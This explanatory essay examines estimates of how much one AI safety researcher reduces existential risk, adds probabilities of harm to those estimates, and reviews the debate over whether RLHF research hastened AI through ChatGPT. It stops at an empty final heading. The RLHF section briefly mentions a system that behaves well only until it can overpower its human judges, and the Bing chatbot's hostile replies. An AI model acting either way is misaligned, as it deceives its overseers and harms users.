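# Counting the harm in estimates of how much one AI safety researcher reduces risk

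## How per-researcher risk figures are built, and why they come out positive

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. It includes technical studies of how models behave and how people can oversee them, as well as research on regulation and the companies that build the systems. The worst outcome it addresses is an existential catastrophe. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the term for human extinction and any equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. People deciding whether to enter the field have tried to estimate how much one more researcher lowers the chance of such a catastrophe. They have posted several estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to find out where effort and money do the most good. These are back-of-the-envelope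 calculations, and most of their inputs are guesses.

A convenient unit is the microdoom, an absolute change of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe. A fall from 20% to 19.9999% is one microdoom, and so is a fall from 70% to 69.9999%. With about 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The probability covers all time, so two people can agree on how much a project cuts the risk over the next ten years but disagree about its microdooms if one of them expects the danger to last for centuries.

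A gross figure is the risk reduction credited to a researcher before expected harm is subtracted, and a net figure is what remains afterward. Nearly all published figures are gross, though few are labeled that way.

Either kind of figure should describe the researcher's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them. If someone equally good would have taken the same job, the counterfactual effect of taking it is close to zero, however important the work is.

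### Three models of one more career

Nikola Jurkovic's three models are deliberately simple, each fitting on a line or two. They assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The logarithmic model has diminishing returns. Suppose that 100,000 people would be the ideal workforce, that a workforce of this size would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the headcount. A field of n people then removes 0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000). Each doubling of the field removes the same 1.2 points, whether it goes from 350 people to 700 or from 35,000 to 70,000. Jurkovic puts the current workforce at 350, so one more person adds

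0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496,

or about 49 microdooms. The answer depends a good deal on where the 20 points start. Here they run from an empty field to the ideal one, which means that the first 350 people have already removed about 10 of them. If all 20 points still lay ahead of the current workforce, the same newcomer would be worth about 101 microdooms.

For the linear model, Jurkovic drops the diminishing returns and assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with each of the 9,650 newcomers contributing equally. That works out to 0.1 / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms, per newcomer.

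The third model accounts for differences between researchers. Jurkovic assumes that the existing 350 researchers together remove 10 percentage points of risk, and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The mean is 0.1 / 350, or 286 microdooms, but few researchers are near it. The median researcher averts 31 microdooms, the one at the 10th percentile 14, and the one at the 90th percentile 269. The top 35 average about 2,600, while the other 315 average about 32.

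The Pareto model's mean of 286 microdooms is much higher than the logarithmic model's 49 almost entirely because the first is an average effect and the second is a marginal one. An average effect is the field's total effect divided by the number of people in it. A marginal effect is what changes when one more person joins, which is what someone choosing a career needs to know. The marginal effect is smaller when returns diminish. If a thousand researchers have some chance of averting disaster, five hundred presumably have well over half that chance. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people average 291 microdooms each and the 351st adds 49.6, about a sixth as much. Applying the same factor to the Pareto mean reduces it to 49.

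### From a career to a year

All of these figures are per career. A handier unit for weighing benefits against harms is the researcher-year, which is one person doing safety research full time for one year. A crude way to convert the figures is to divide them by the length of a career. Jurkovic's models count researchers but don't include career length, so whoever converts the figures has to assume one.

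| Model | Microdooms per career | Per year, 5-year career | Per year, 10-year career | Per year, 30-year career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 49.6 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Linear | 10.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Pareto, mean | 286 | 57 | 29 | 9.5 |
| Pareto, median | 31 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Pareto, 10th percentile | 14 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.47 |

Jurkovic concludes that one additional professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. This is true over a career, but some of the single-year figures in the cells on the right are below one microdoom.

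Shorter careers make each year look more valuable, but part of this is an artefact of dividing a fixed total by fewer years. These models keep the removable risk at 10 or 20 points whether researchers have five years or thirty. But if powerful AI arrives in five years, a field of fixed size does only a sixth of the research it would do in thirty, and presumably removes less risk. Someone who expects AI soon should probably reduce the total as well as the number of years, and the figure per year may then hardly change.

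The headcount of 350 also needs updating. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, cites a count from September 2025 of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The two counts surely draw the boundary of the field differently, but both are several times 350, and the logarithmic model is very sensitive to this number. With 1,100 people already at work, one more career averts about 16 microdooms; with 3,000, about 6. Over a ten-year career that comes to 1.6 or 0.6 microdooms per researcher-year, against 5 with the old headcount. (The linear model does not budge, since a straight line has the same slope everywhere.)

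### The 2026 calculator

A calculation that starts from accumulated research effort avoids some of the problems with career length. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between safety research and entrepreneurship, published such a calculation in April 2026 as a spreadsheet in which readers can change every input.

The spreadsheet's first input is the probability of an AI catastrophe. The second is tractability, a guess at what percentage of that probability each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes, 5% by default. (The idea comes from comments on a similar table that Jordan Taylor made in 2022, where one reader suggested 5 to 10%.) The third is productivity. A beginner counts as 0.30 of an average researcher for the first two years, 0.70 for the next two and 0.80 after that, based on a study of how unevenly academics at Norwegian universities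 publish. In the spreadsheet, the career ends when artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most cognitive work) arrives, which gives a student graduating in 2029 about 3.6 working years under the default forecast. Weighted for productivity, those years count as 1.7 researcher-years, out of a field total of roughly 15,000.

The productivity weights also imply that dividing a career into equal years overstates the first year's value. In that 3.6-year career, the first year accounts for about 17% of the total value, whereas equal shares would give it 28%.

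The last input is replaceability. By default, Hazem counts only 30% of the work as counterfactual, and calls this a judgement call. The evidence offered against full replaceability is that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. These figures could equally support replaceability, because having more applicants makes it more likely that someone else would have filled the post, unless most of them could not do the job.

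The spreadsheet's output is in dollars of donations to global health charities, but the same inputs combine into microdooms without much trouble. At the margin, the gross figure for one researcher-year of average quality is

catastrophe probability × 5% × log₂(1 + 1/15,000) × 30%.

At a catastrophe probability of 25%, this gives 0.36 microdooms, or 1.2 if the researcher is irreplaceable. At the spreadsheet's default of 0.75%, it gives 0.011.

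Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem added a correction on 18 May 2026, after a member of the group objected. The post also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which does not exist; the real one dates from January 2023. Hazem warns in the correction that other numbers are probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. The headline dollar figure depends on the 0.75%, so it is not worth repeating. The structure of the calculation is still reasonable, but a 33-fold error in one input passed straight through to the output, and the result did not look odd enough to reveal it.

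The default risk level also limits how much risk safety work could remove. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.75%, there are only 7,500 microdooms to avert. A field of 1,100 people that eliminated the risk would average 6.8 microdooms per person. Jurkovic's figures would be impossible in that case, because they require removing 20 percentage points of risk.

### Why no version can give a negative number

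The models differ, but they all start with a reduction in risk that the field as a whole achieves, or would achieve if it grew, and divide it among the people in the field. Because that total is positive, each person's share is positive too.

In the logarithmic model, one more person reduces risk by about 0.2 / (n × ln(100,000)), which shrinks as the field grows but stays above zero for every n. The linear model assumes that each added researcher reduces risk. The lowest possible value of a Pareto distribution is above zero, so even the least useful of Jurkovic's 350 researchers averts some risk in that model. The calculator multiplies factors that cannot be negative, so its result cannot be negative either. Its replaceability factor runs from "fully replaceable" to "irreplaceable", so it cannot represent a newcomer who takes a post from someone better, whose counterfactual effect could be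 negative even if their work is helpful.

Pessimistic inputs therefore only move the estimate towards zero. The beliefs Hazem says a person would need in order to reject safety work as a career include a catastrophe risk below 0.38%, research that hardly reduces it, near-total replaceability, a civilisation likely to die out from other causes anyway, and AI catastrophes from which humanity usually recovers. All of these make the benefit smaller, but the list doesn't include the belief that the work does damage.

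The assumption that the total is positive is defensible. Several hundred people who set out to reduce a risk should, other things equal, reduce it somewhat, even if some of them increase it. But nobody has measured the total. Hazem acknowledges this about the 5% per doubling, the input that inspires the least confidence, and Jurkovic's 10 and 20 points are parameters that a user can set to anything. The estimates come out positive because their inputs assume a positive effect, so the positive result isn't evidence that the work helps.

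Commenting on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens praised much of the analysis but called possible net harm the "biggest thing missing from the model". He believes that much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. He also worries, with less confidence, that work on aligning today's models crowds out more important long-term research. Hazem replied that the possibility of net harm had not come to mind before, and tentatively suggested adding a 10% chance of it to the model. A reader of Jurkovic's models had made a similar point, listing work that raises the risk or wastes the time of more productive people among the reasons to expect a lower figure.

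Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, went further in the same thread. He thinks the size of the effect is never in doubt and the only difficulty is getting its sign right. He counts even work that is merely nonsense as negative because it distracts people, and he thinks work whose importance its author exaggerates feeds a false hope that the problem is under control. The claim about nonsense seems too strong, since a paper that almost nobody reads wastes little beyond its author's time and salary. The claim about exaggeration is harder to dismiss, because the work that draws the most attention can also mislead the most people.

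Dickens and Yudkowsky point out that the estimates omit the harm, but neither puts a number on it. Safety research could raise the risk by speeding up AI capabilities, contributing to a race between developers, encouraging bolder deployment, giving false assurance, or releasing hazardous ideas.

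## Putting a minus sign into the arithmetic

Two corrections can turn a gross figure into a net one, and people often confuse them. Safety research can achieve its aim and still do some harm, for example by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. The first correction subtracts this harm from every contribution. Research can also backfire, meaning it raises risk on balance. Nobody can tell in advance which projects will backfire, so the second correction assigns a probability to backfire and averages over the possible outcomes.

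The two corrections can give the same result for one researcher and different results for another. Suppose one researcher has a gross figure of 49 microdooms over a career, as in Jurkovic's logarithmic model, and a less effective one has 5. If every career also does 10 microdooms of side harm, the stronger researcher nets 39 and the weaker one −5. If there is instead no side harm, but each career has a 10% chance of backfiring and doing as much harm as it would have done good, the stronger researcher again nets about 39, but the weaker one nets 4 and should go ahead. The side harm stays the same size however little good the work does. The chance of backfire reduces both figures by the same proportion, so it can't make the weaker researcher's figure negative without also making the stronger one's negative.

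A researcher can often reduce a project's harmful side effects without giving it up, say by leaving a detail out of a paper. But if it's unclear whether the project as a whole does more good than harm, changing details won't help much, and the researcher needs to find out more or choose something else.

It is easy to count the same harm twice. Someone might subtract 10 microdooms because safety work speeds up AI, and then cite that speedup as the reason for being only 90% sure that the work helps. Anyone who estimates each harm separately should use the sign probability only for whatever the list of harms leaves out.

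### The formula and its break-even point

Let q be the chance that a contribution has any effect on risk, and p the sign probability, which is the chance that it lowers risk rather than raises it, given that it has some effect. Let b be the benefit in microdooms if it helps and h the harm in microdooms if it backfires. There are then three possible outcomes. With probability 1 − q nothing happens, with probability q·p the risk falls by b, and with probability q·(1 − p) it rises by h. The expected reduction in risk is

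E = q[p·b − (1 − p)·h].

This is zero when p·b equals (1 − p)·h. Solving for p gives the break-even sign probability,

p* = h / (b + h).

If the harm would be 0.3 times the benefit, the work is worth doing in expectation as long as any effect it has is more than 23% likely to be good. The threshold is 50% if harm and benefit would be equal, and 75% if the harm would be three times the benefit. These thresholds don't depend on q, the chance that the work has any effect. A low q brings the expected value closer to zero but doesn't change its sign.

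The break-even point does depend on q if there is also a side harm c. This term belongs outside the brackets, because a project that makes no progress on safety can still cause the side harm. q then has to mean the chance of any effect beyond the side harm. The break-even point becomes (h + c/q) / (b + h). With q at 1, a benefit and a harm of 49 microdooms each, and a side harm of 10, it rises from 50% to 60%.

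To apply the formula to a published gross figure, note that such a figure corresponds to q·b, the benefit averaged over the chance that the work has no effect, with p silently set to 1. The net figure, before side costs, is therefore

gross figure × [p − (1 − p)·h/b].

When harm and benefit are the same size, the bracket simplifies to 2p − 1. Starting from 49 microdooms, this leaves about 39 at a sign probability of 0.9, 10 at 0.6 and 1 at 0.51. Other ratios of harm to benefit give these net figures:

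| Sign probability | Harm 0.3 × benefit | Harm = benefit | Harm 3 × benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 | 39 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 10 | −29 |
| 0.51 | 18 | 1 | −47 |

A 10% chance of backfire lowers the net figure only a little, unless the backfire would be several times larger than the benefit. The problem is more serious when p is closer to 0.5. Each percentage point of p changes the net figure by about one microdoom if the harm and benefit are equal in size, and by about two if the harm is three times the benefit. Hardly anyone could defend an estimate of p to within ten percentage points. If someone's estimate of 0.6 means "between 0.5 and 0.7", then with equal sizes the net figure is between 0 and 20 microdooms, even if the gross figure of 49 is exactly right.

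Using field-wide averages in the formula can also give the wrong answer, because p and b must describe the same piece of work and the two may be related across a field. Suppose half of all careers are modest, with 10 microdooms at stake and a sign probability of 0.95, and the other half are ambitious, with 88 at stake and a sign probability of 0.6. The average stake is 49 and the average sign probability is 0.775, which gives a net 27 microdooms if the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. Calculating each half separately and averaging the results gives 13. The averages overstate the net figure by a factor of two because the careers with more at stake are also more likely to backfire.

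Jurkovic's Pareto model, in which 10% of the researchers account for 90% of the impact, allows a more extreme case. If the work of that 10% did as much harm as the model assumes it does good, the field would raise risk by 8 percentage points instead of lowering it by 10, even though nine researchers in ten were helping. There is no evidence that the field looks like this, but a count of how many researchers do useful work can't rule it out. Estimating the total requires a sign probability that weights each researcher by the size of their effect.

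### A 90% chance of helping

Hazem expressed the suggested chance of net harm as a 90% chance that each doubling of safety staff reduces AI risk by 10% and a 10% chance that each doubling increases it by 10%. Hazem wondered whether this was too rudimentary.

The proposal is a special case of the formula, with p at 0.9 and harm equal to benefit. The expected reduction per doubling is 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10%, or 8%, so the possibility of harm removes a fifth of the gross figure. However, the proposal's 10% is twice the spreadsheet's default of 5% per doubling, so entering the whole proposal would raise the estimate. With the default inputs and a catastrophe probability of 25%, the gross figure for one average researcher-year is 0.36 microdooms. The proposal as written gives 0.58. Keeping the default 5% for both benefit and harm gives 0.29, and only this figure isolates the effect of the minus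 sign.

The 8% also holds only for the first doubling. On the helpful branch, each doubling removes a tenth of a shrinking risk, and on the harmful branch, each adds a tenth of a growing risk. After ten doublings from a starting risk of 25%, there is a 90% chance that the risk has fallen to about 9% and a 10% chance that it has risen to 65%. The average is 14%, compared with 11% if every doubling cut the risk by 8%. If nobody learned along the way which branch applied, the twelfth doubling would raise the expected risk. This makes no difference for one newcomer, who adds only a tiny fraction of a doubling, but it matters to a funder who wants to make the field a hundred times larger. That funder should expect to look for evidence about which branch applies before the field gets that large.

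Hazem's wording applies the uncertainty to the field as a whole, so that safety work either helps or doesn't. One could also read a 10% chance of backfire as a claim about individuals, with one researcher in ten doing harm. The expected value for a newcomer is the same under both readings, 39 microdooms, down from 49, but the implications for the field are quite different. If the effects of 1,100 researchers are about equal in size and independent in sign, the harmful tenth offsets some of the good that the others do, and the field is practically certain to lower risk. If everyone's effect has the same sign, there is a 10% chance that all 1,100 are making things worse, and hiring more people doesn't reduce that chance.

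The right reading depends on the kind of harm. A careless publication is one person's mistake. But if progress on making today's models well-behaved mainly helps companies sell them, all work on that problem has the same sign, however careful the researchers are. Real uncertainty is presumably a mixture of the two, which a single p cannot express.

Dickens, whose comment had prompted the proposal, was not sure about modelling it this way. He thought that before people start a career in safety, they should be able to explain why past work in the field did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. In his view, this explanation matters more than another input in a spreadsheet. A value of 0.9 in the formula is an average over many projects, and someone who knows what separates the good projects from the bad should not use that average for their own.

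### The inputs of a cross-cause model

A more elaborate model that allowed for harm already existed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good with limited money, released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction, and users can change its inputs. Dickens helped design and write it.

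Rethink Priorities simulates each project with 150,000 samples. In each sample, the project is randomly assigned its full value if it succeeds, zero if it has no effect, or a negative value if it does harm. Rethink Priorities chose this over discounting every sample because a discount would hide how often a project achieves nothing or backfires.

The written overview says only that AI projects have a nontrivial chance of raising risk by default. The numbers were in the tool's adjustable fields, and users noted them down. A small AI safety project had a 96.4% chance of no effect, and a megaproject costing billions of dollars had a 97.3% chance. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and a bad effect was 30% as large as a good one.

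In the notation above, q is about 0.03, p is 0.7 and h is 0.3b. The break-even sign probability is 23%, well below p. The bracket is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61, which reduces a gross figure of 49 microdooms to about 30.

The 30% for harm means 30% of the benefit that the project would have had, so for a person whose benefit is 49 microdooms, the harm is about 15. The figure is easy to misread because the input is expressed as a 30% increase in the probability of extinction. Applying that increase to a total risk of 20% would give a harm of 6 percentage points, or 60,000 microdooms. The break-even sign probability would then be 99.9%, and practically nobody could justify working in the field.

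The people who chose the inputs say they deserve very little weight. Rethink Priorities had set out to provide defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but the team could not agree on what these were and decided to distance itself from the numbers. They are placeholders, and nobody has measured any of them. For example, the megaproject has a lower chance of having any effect than the small project, with the same split between good and bad. A reader pointed out that spending billions of dollars should be more likely to have some effect, in either direction, and a member of the team agreed.

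Another member of the team thought it plausible that the megaproject should have a somewhat higher chance of an effect and a lower chance that the effect is good, since a few billion dollars would probably shake things up one way or another. Suppose its chance of an effect doubles to 5.4% and its sign probability falls to 0.5. The expected value then rises by about 15%, while the chance of a backfire more than triples, from 0.8% to 2.7%. For an actor who cares only about the expected value, the revised project is slightly better, which is hard to square with the ordinary sense that it has become more dangerous. (Weightings that penalise the chance of doing harm can reverse the verdict.)

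The assumption that a backfire is smaller than a success deserves as much doubt as the 70/30 split. Some support for it comes from the fact that researchers are aiming at the benefit, and they or their critics can stop work that visibly goes wrong. But a safety method does good only if developers adopt it, while an idea that helps someone build more powerful systems can take effect without the safety field's cooperation. A single ratio is also crude, because harmful effects might follow a different distribution from helpful ones. When a reader suggested this, Rethink Priorities agreed that separate settings would be more realistic, but had preferred to keep the tool simpler.

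The factor of 0.61 covers only the chance of a wrong sign, and the model leaves out side costs. A project with zero effect in the model still pays salaries and uses up opportunities, but Rethink Priorities left such things out because they are hard to predict or small compared with the intended effect. The model's 2026 successor, which Rethink Priorities uses to allocate donations between charitable funds, doesn't include second-order effects either. This is a real gap for safety research, since both successful and failed work could speed up AI as a side effect.

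When the model allows for a long future, the simulation's average for an AI project swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 samples, and stabilizes only after billions. In most samples the project has no effect, but in a few it saves or ends a future with an enormous population. The largest of these effects determines the average. If a quarter of the effects are harmful, roughly a quarter of the runs can be expected to end with a negative average, whatever the true expected value is.

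Counting in microdooms avoids this problem, because the calculation leaves out the value of the future and the formula gives the expectation exactly. But it also counts every microdoom the same, whether the future at risk is large or small. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would go on to colonise space quickly, their expected value could be hugely negative. The net figure in microdooms could still be well above zero in that case.

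### Counting the same thing twice

Before anyone multiplies a published figure by 0.61 or 0.8, they need to know what the figure already contains.

In Jurkovic's Pareto model, the existing 350 researchers reduce risk by 10 percentage points, a mean of 286 microdooms each. Whether to correct this figure for harm depends on how it was estimated. If someone compared the actual world with one in which the field had never existed, the 10 points are a net total, because the comparison already includes any harm from safety research speeding up AI or misleading people. Multiplying the mean by 0.61, which gives 174, would then subtract the harm a second time. If someone instead thought of the useful things the field has done and guessed their combined effect, the 10 points are a gross total and the correction is needed.

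Whoever fills in the 10 points has to decide which comparison they mean. Most people who guess at such totals probably picture the research working, which is a reason to treat the results as gross. Hazem's proposed 10% per doubling is clearly gross, because it applies only if safety work helps.

Even if the net total is positive, it is weak evidence about the effect of adding one more person. The first few hundred researchers may have done a great deal of good with ideas that are now used up, while newcomers may mostly add to the harms. An estimate for a newcomer should therefore use values of p, b and h specific to that person.

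The other common mistake concerns the chance of no effect. It is tempting to take all of the cross-cause model's inputs together and apply them to 49 microdooms:

49 × 0.036 × 0.61 ≈ 1.1.

This is too low by a factor of about 28. The 49 microdooms are already an average that includes the many researchers whose work changes nothing, but the benefit in the cross-cause model is what a project achieves if it succeeds, so it must still be discounted for the chance of no effect. If 96.4% of careers have no effect and the average is 49, a career that does have an effect must be worth about 1,360 microdooms when it helps. Using 1,360 and q = 0.036 in the formula gives 30 again.

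The factor of 0.036 does apply to the model's own small AI project. According to the tool's text, which a reader quoted under the Rethink Priorities overview, the project reduces absolute existential risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055. Taken at face value, that is 1 to 55 microdooms if the project succeeds, and the expected value is between 0.02 and 1.2 microdooms. The range for success looks much like Jurkovic's figures for a career, but those figures are averages.

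A reader of the overview objected to including a separate chance of no effect. The reader argued that effects vary continuously, so an effect of exactly zero should have zero probability, and that one could set q to 1 and shrink the benefit until the expected value stayed the same. Rethink Priorities replied that zero in the model means the project averted no disaster, even if it changed the probability of one. But a microdoom is itself a change in probability. If someone estimates that a project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 49 in a million, that figure already accounts for the likelihood that the project won't change the outcome, so they shouldn't discount it again for that reason.

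Replaceability can cause a similar mistake. A replacement who would have done the same work would also have caused the same harm, so the 2026 calculator's 30% for replaceability has to multiply the harm as well as the benefit. With p at 0.9 and equal sizes, this leaves 24% of the original benefit. Applying the 30% to the benefit alone leaves 17%, because it counts harm that would have happened anyway. The multiplier on the harm should be higher than 30% only if the replacement would have been more careful.

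## How safety research speeds up AI development

For technical work, most of the side harm in the formula is probably capabilities spillover, which is progress in AI systems' abilities or usefulness that results from safety research. When developers adopt a safety result in their products, the products become more useful and attract more revenue and investment. That money then pays for research and computing power that bring powerful AI sooner. A contribution's timeline shift is the number of days by which it speeds up or delays the arrival of powerful AI.

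At every link in the chain, some of the apparent effect would have happened without the researcher. Another group might have found the same result. Developers might have used a substitute that was almost as good, or investors might have put in the same money a few months later, when the next product impressed them. The remaining fractions have to be multiplied together, so if the researcher is responsible for half of the apparent effect at each of four links, only a sixteenth of the total effect is due to the researcher.

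Most of the argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because this safety research clearly ended up in a very successful product.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

A language model starts by learning to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it good at following instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model stands in for the human raters, a limited number of judgements can guide a large amount of training. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns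 to imitate good answers that people have written or selected.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and explained why in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He believed the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have people judge what the systems do. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on such expensive judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems, such as the possibility that a system would behave well only until it could overpower the people judging it. Christiano wanted to get a basic version working so that others would study these problems.

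The method moved quickly from research to product. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first version for language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano accepts that there was some spillover but argues that it was small. When he wrote the essay, he thought RLHF hardly affected what AI companies earned, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and cruder fixes can handle the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more valuable over time, but he also thought it would become more certain that commercial developers would have adopted it anyway. More generally, he expects safety researchers to account for a small share of capabilities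 progress, because they are few, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field.

The point about the number of researchers is weaker for a particular technique. Machine learning as a whole has many researchers, but the point depends on how many are working on the same bottleneck, and in 2017 few others were trying to train language models on human judgements. Christiano acknowledges that the details of a case can show his general expectation to be wrong.

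He also objects to slowing AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He also thinks that progress would later make up much of the delay.

In a footnote that he added long after publishing the essay, Christiano makes what he calls wild guesses about the size of his own effect. He thinks his involvement in RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. He guesses that he sped up progress during this period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

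They are at least consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. They also pass a rough test of scale. If the top 100 people each had about the same effect as Christiano, together they accounted for roughly 30% of the progress made in those years, which is not absurd. An estimate of a month per person would be much harder to believe, because 100 people would then have brought powerful AI forward by more than eight years in the space of four. (The test is only rough because individual effects can add up to more than the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each can claim all of it.)

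Christiano's estimate of a few days also covers more than RLHF. He thinks the stronger argument for harm is that people with safety motives helped train language models at all, so his figure for RLHF alone would presumably be lower.

### Ten billion dollars of extra investment

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published the essay, disagreed with him in the comments. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

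Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. Many other things influence how much people invest in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leadership and Microsoft's willingness to invest. He thought that if each of them got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. But only variances, not effects, have to add up to 100%, as explained in a later comment in the thread. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because the square root of 100 × 10² is 100.

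Habryka then explained how the $10 billion could fit into total AI investment. He guessed that the total in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would then need to account for 8–20% of the $50–125 billion in variation due to products, which Habryka thought was about right for by far the biggest AI product of recent years. Another commenter doubted that the large technology companies could spend so much so quickly. But if the total is smaller, the same method gives a proportionally smaller figure for ChatGPT, so the percentage increase in investment stays about the same.

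After seeing how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. The two then compared timeline shifts, a better measure here because the harm comes from advanced AI arriving earlier.

| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | How much earlier powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
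| 2–5% more AI investment in a single year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The whole ChatGPT release | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The extra investment from ChatGPT, with some chance of a much fiercer race | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thinks much of the extra money went to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. He guesses that a dollar of that extra money shortens timelines three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He also gives some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race between developers.

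If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for one year would produce 1 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress. Christiano's figure of less than a week therefore implies diminishing returns, which is reasonable because companies can't instantly turn money into skilled researchers. Applying Habryka's multiplier to the proportional figure gives 3 to 13 weeks. His estimate of 8–16 weeks is possible, but it requires either generous assumptions about what the money buys or an investment increase that lasts more than one year.

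The other way to check is to ask when investors would have noticed how good language models were without ChatGPT. Christiano thinks ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated the models, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. In that case, ChatGPT moved a wave of investment forward by 15 weeks. Powerful AI would arrive 15 weeks earlier only if everything else it depends on, such as the supply of chips, had moved forward by as much. A shift of a few weeks is more likely, which fits Christiano's range better than Habryka's. The higher range would require ChatGPT to have permanently changed how much companies spend or how hard they compete. That is possible, but the exchange contains no way to measure it.

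### Would supervised training have done nearly as well?

The estimates for ChatGPT cover the effect of the whole release, and RLHF accounts for only part of it. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it much easier to try than earlier models. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues instead of RLHF. Habryka disagreed and said this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

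The timeline shift attributed to RLHF depends heavily on how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF. Habryka credits RLHF with at least half, and half of Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks is 3.5 to 14 days. If supervised training would have achieved 90% of the effect, RLHF is responsible for the remaining tenth, or 0.7 to 2.8 days.

Habryka favours the higher share because he thinks RLHF can train a model for a much wider range of goals. He thinks good data for supervised training would have been harder to produce, and that developers would have had less control over details such as whether the model says controversial things. He thinks such remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thinks the biggest problem was that their underlying models were far weaker.

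Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a partial test of how much RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement when text-davinci-002 replaced the original GPT-3 model and a much less clear one after that. Another had tried several times to get interesting dialogue out of text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better.

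This comparison is messy because the two models may also have differed in their training data. According to a commenter who cites OpenAI's documentation, the baseline model, text-davinci-002, learned from model outputs that human reviewers had rated most highly. It therefore also used human feedback, though in a simpler way, and some people would call this a form of reinforcement learning. Without research on RLHF, OpenAI might not have had this technique either, in which case comparing the two models would understate what the research contributed.

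A second test came in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot for Bing, also known as Sydney, that soon became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, the case showed that the next best method did not produce a viable product. One participant in the thread replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, and that supervised training on highly rated answers could do much better. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early-2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those two models used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data could be the explanation but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

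Another commenter suggested that the two methods might produce about equally good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. This seems the most useful way to think about the dispute because, as Branwen also pointed out, a large company considering putting its name on a chatbot has to worry about the worst answers hostile users can get out of it. Average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to those answers, so the two davinci models could differ greatly in commercial value even though their scores differ only modestly. This only somewhat favours Habryka, because the best example of a commercial failure without RLHF is a product that may have had other faults.

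### The argument that someone else would have done it

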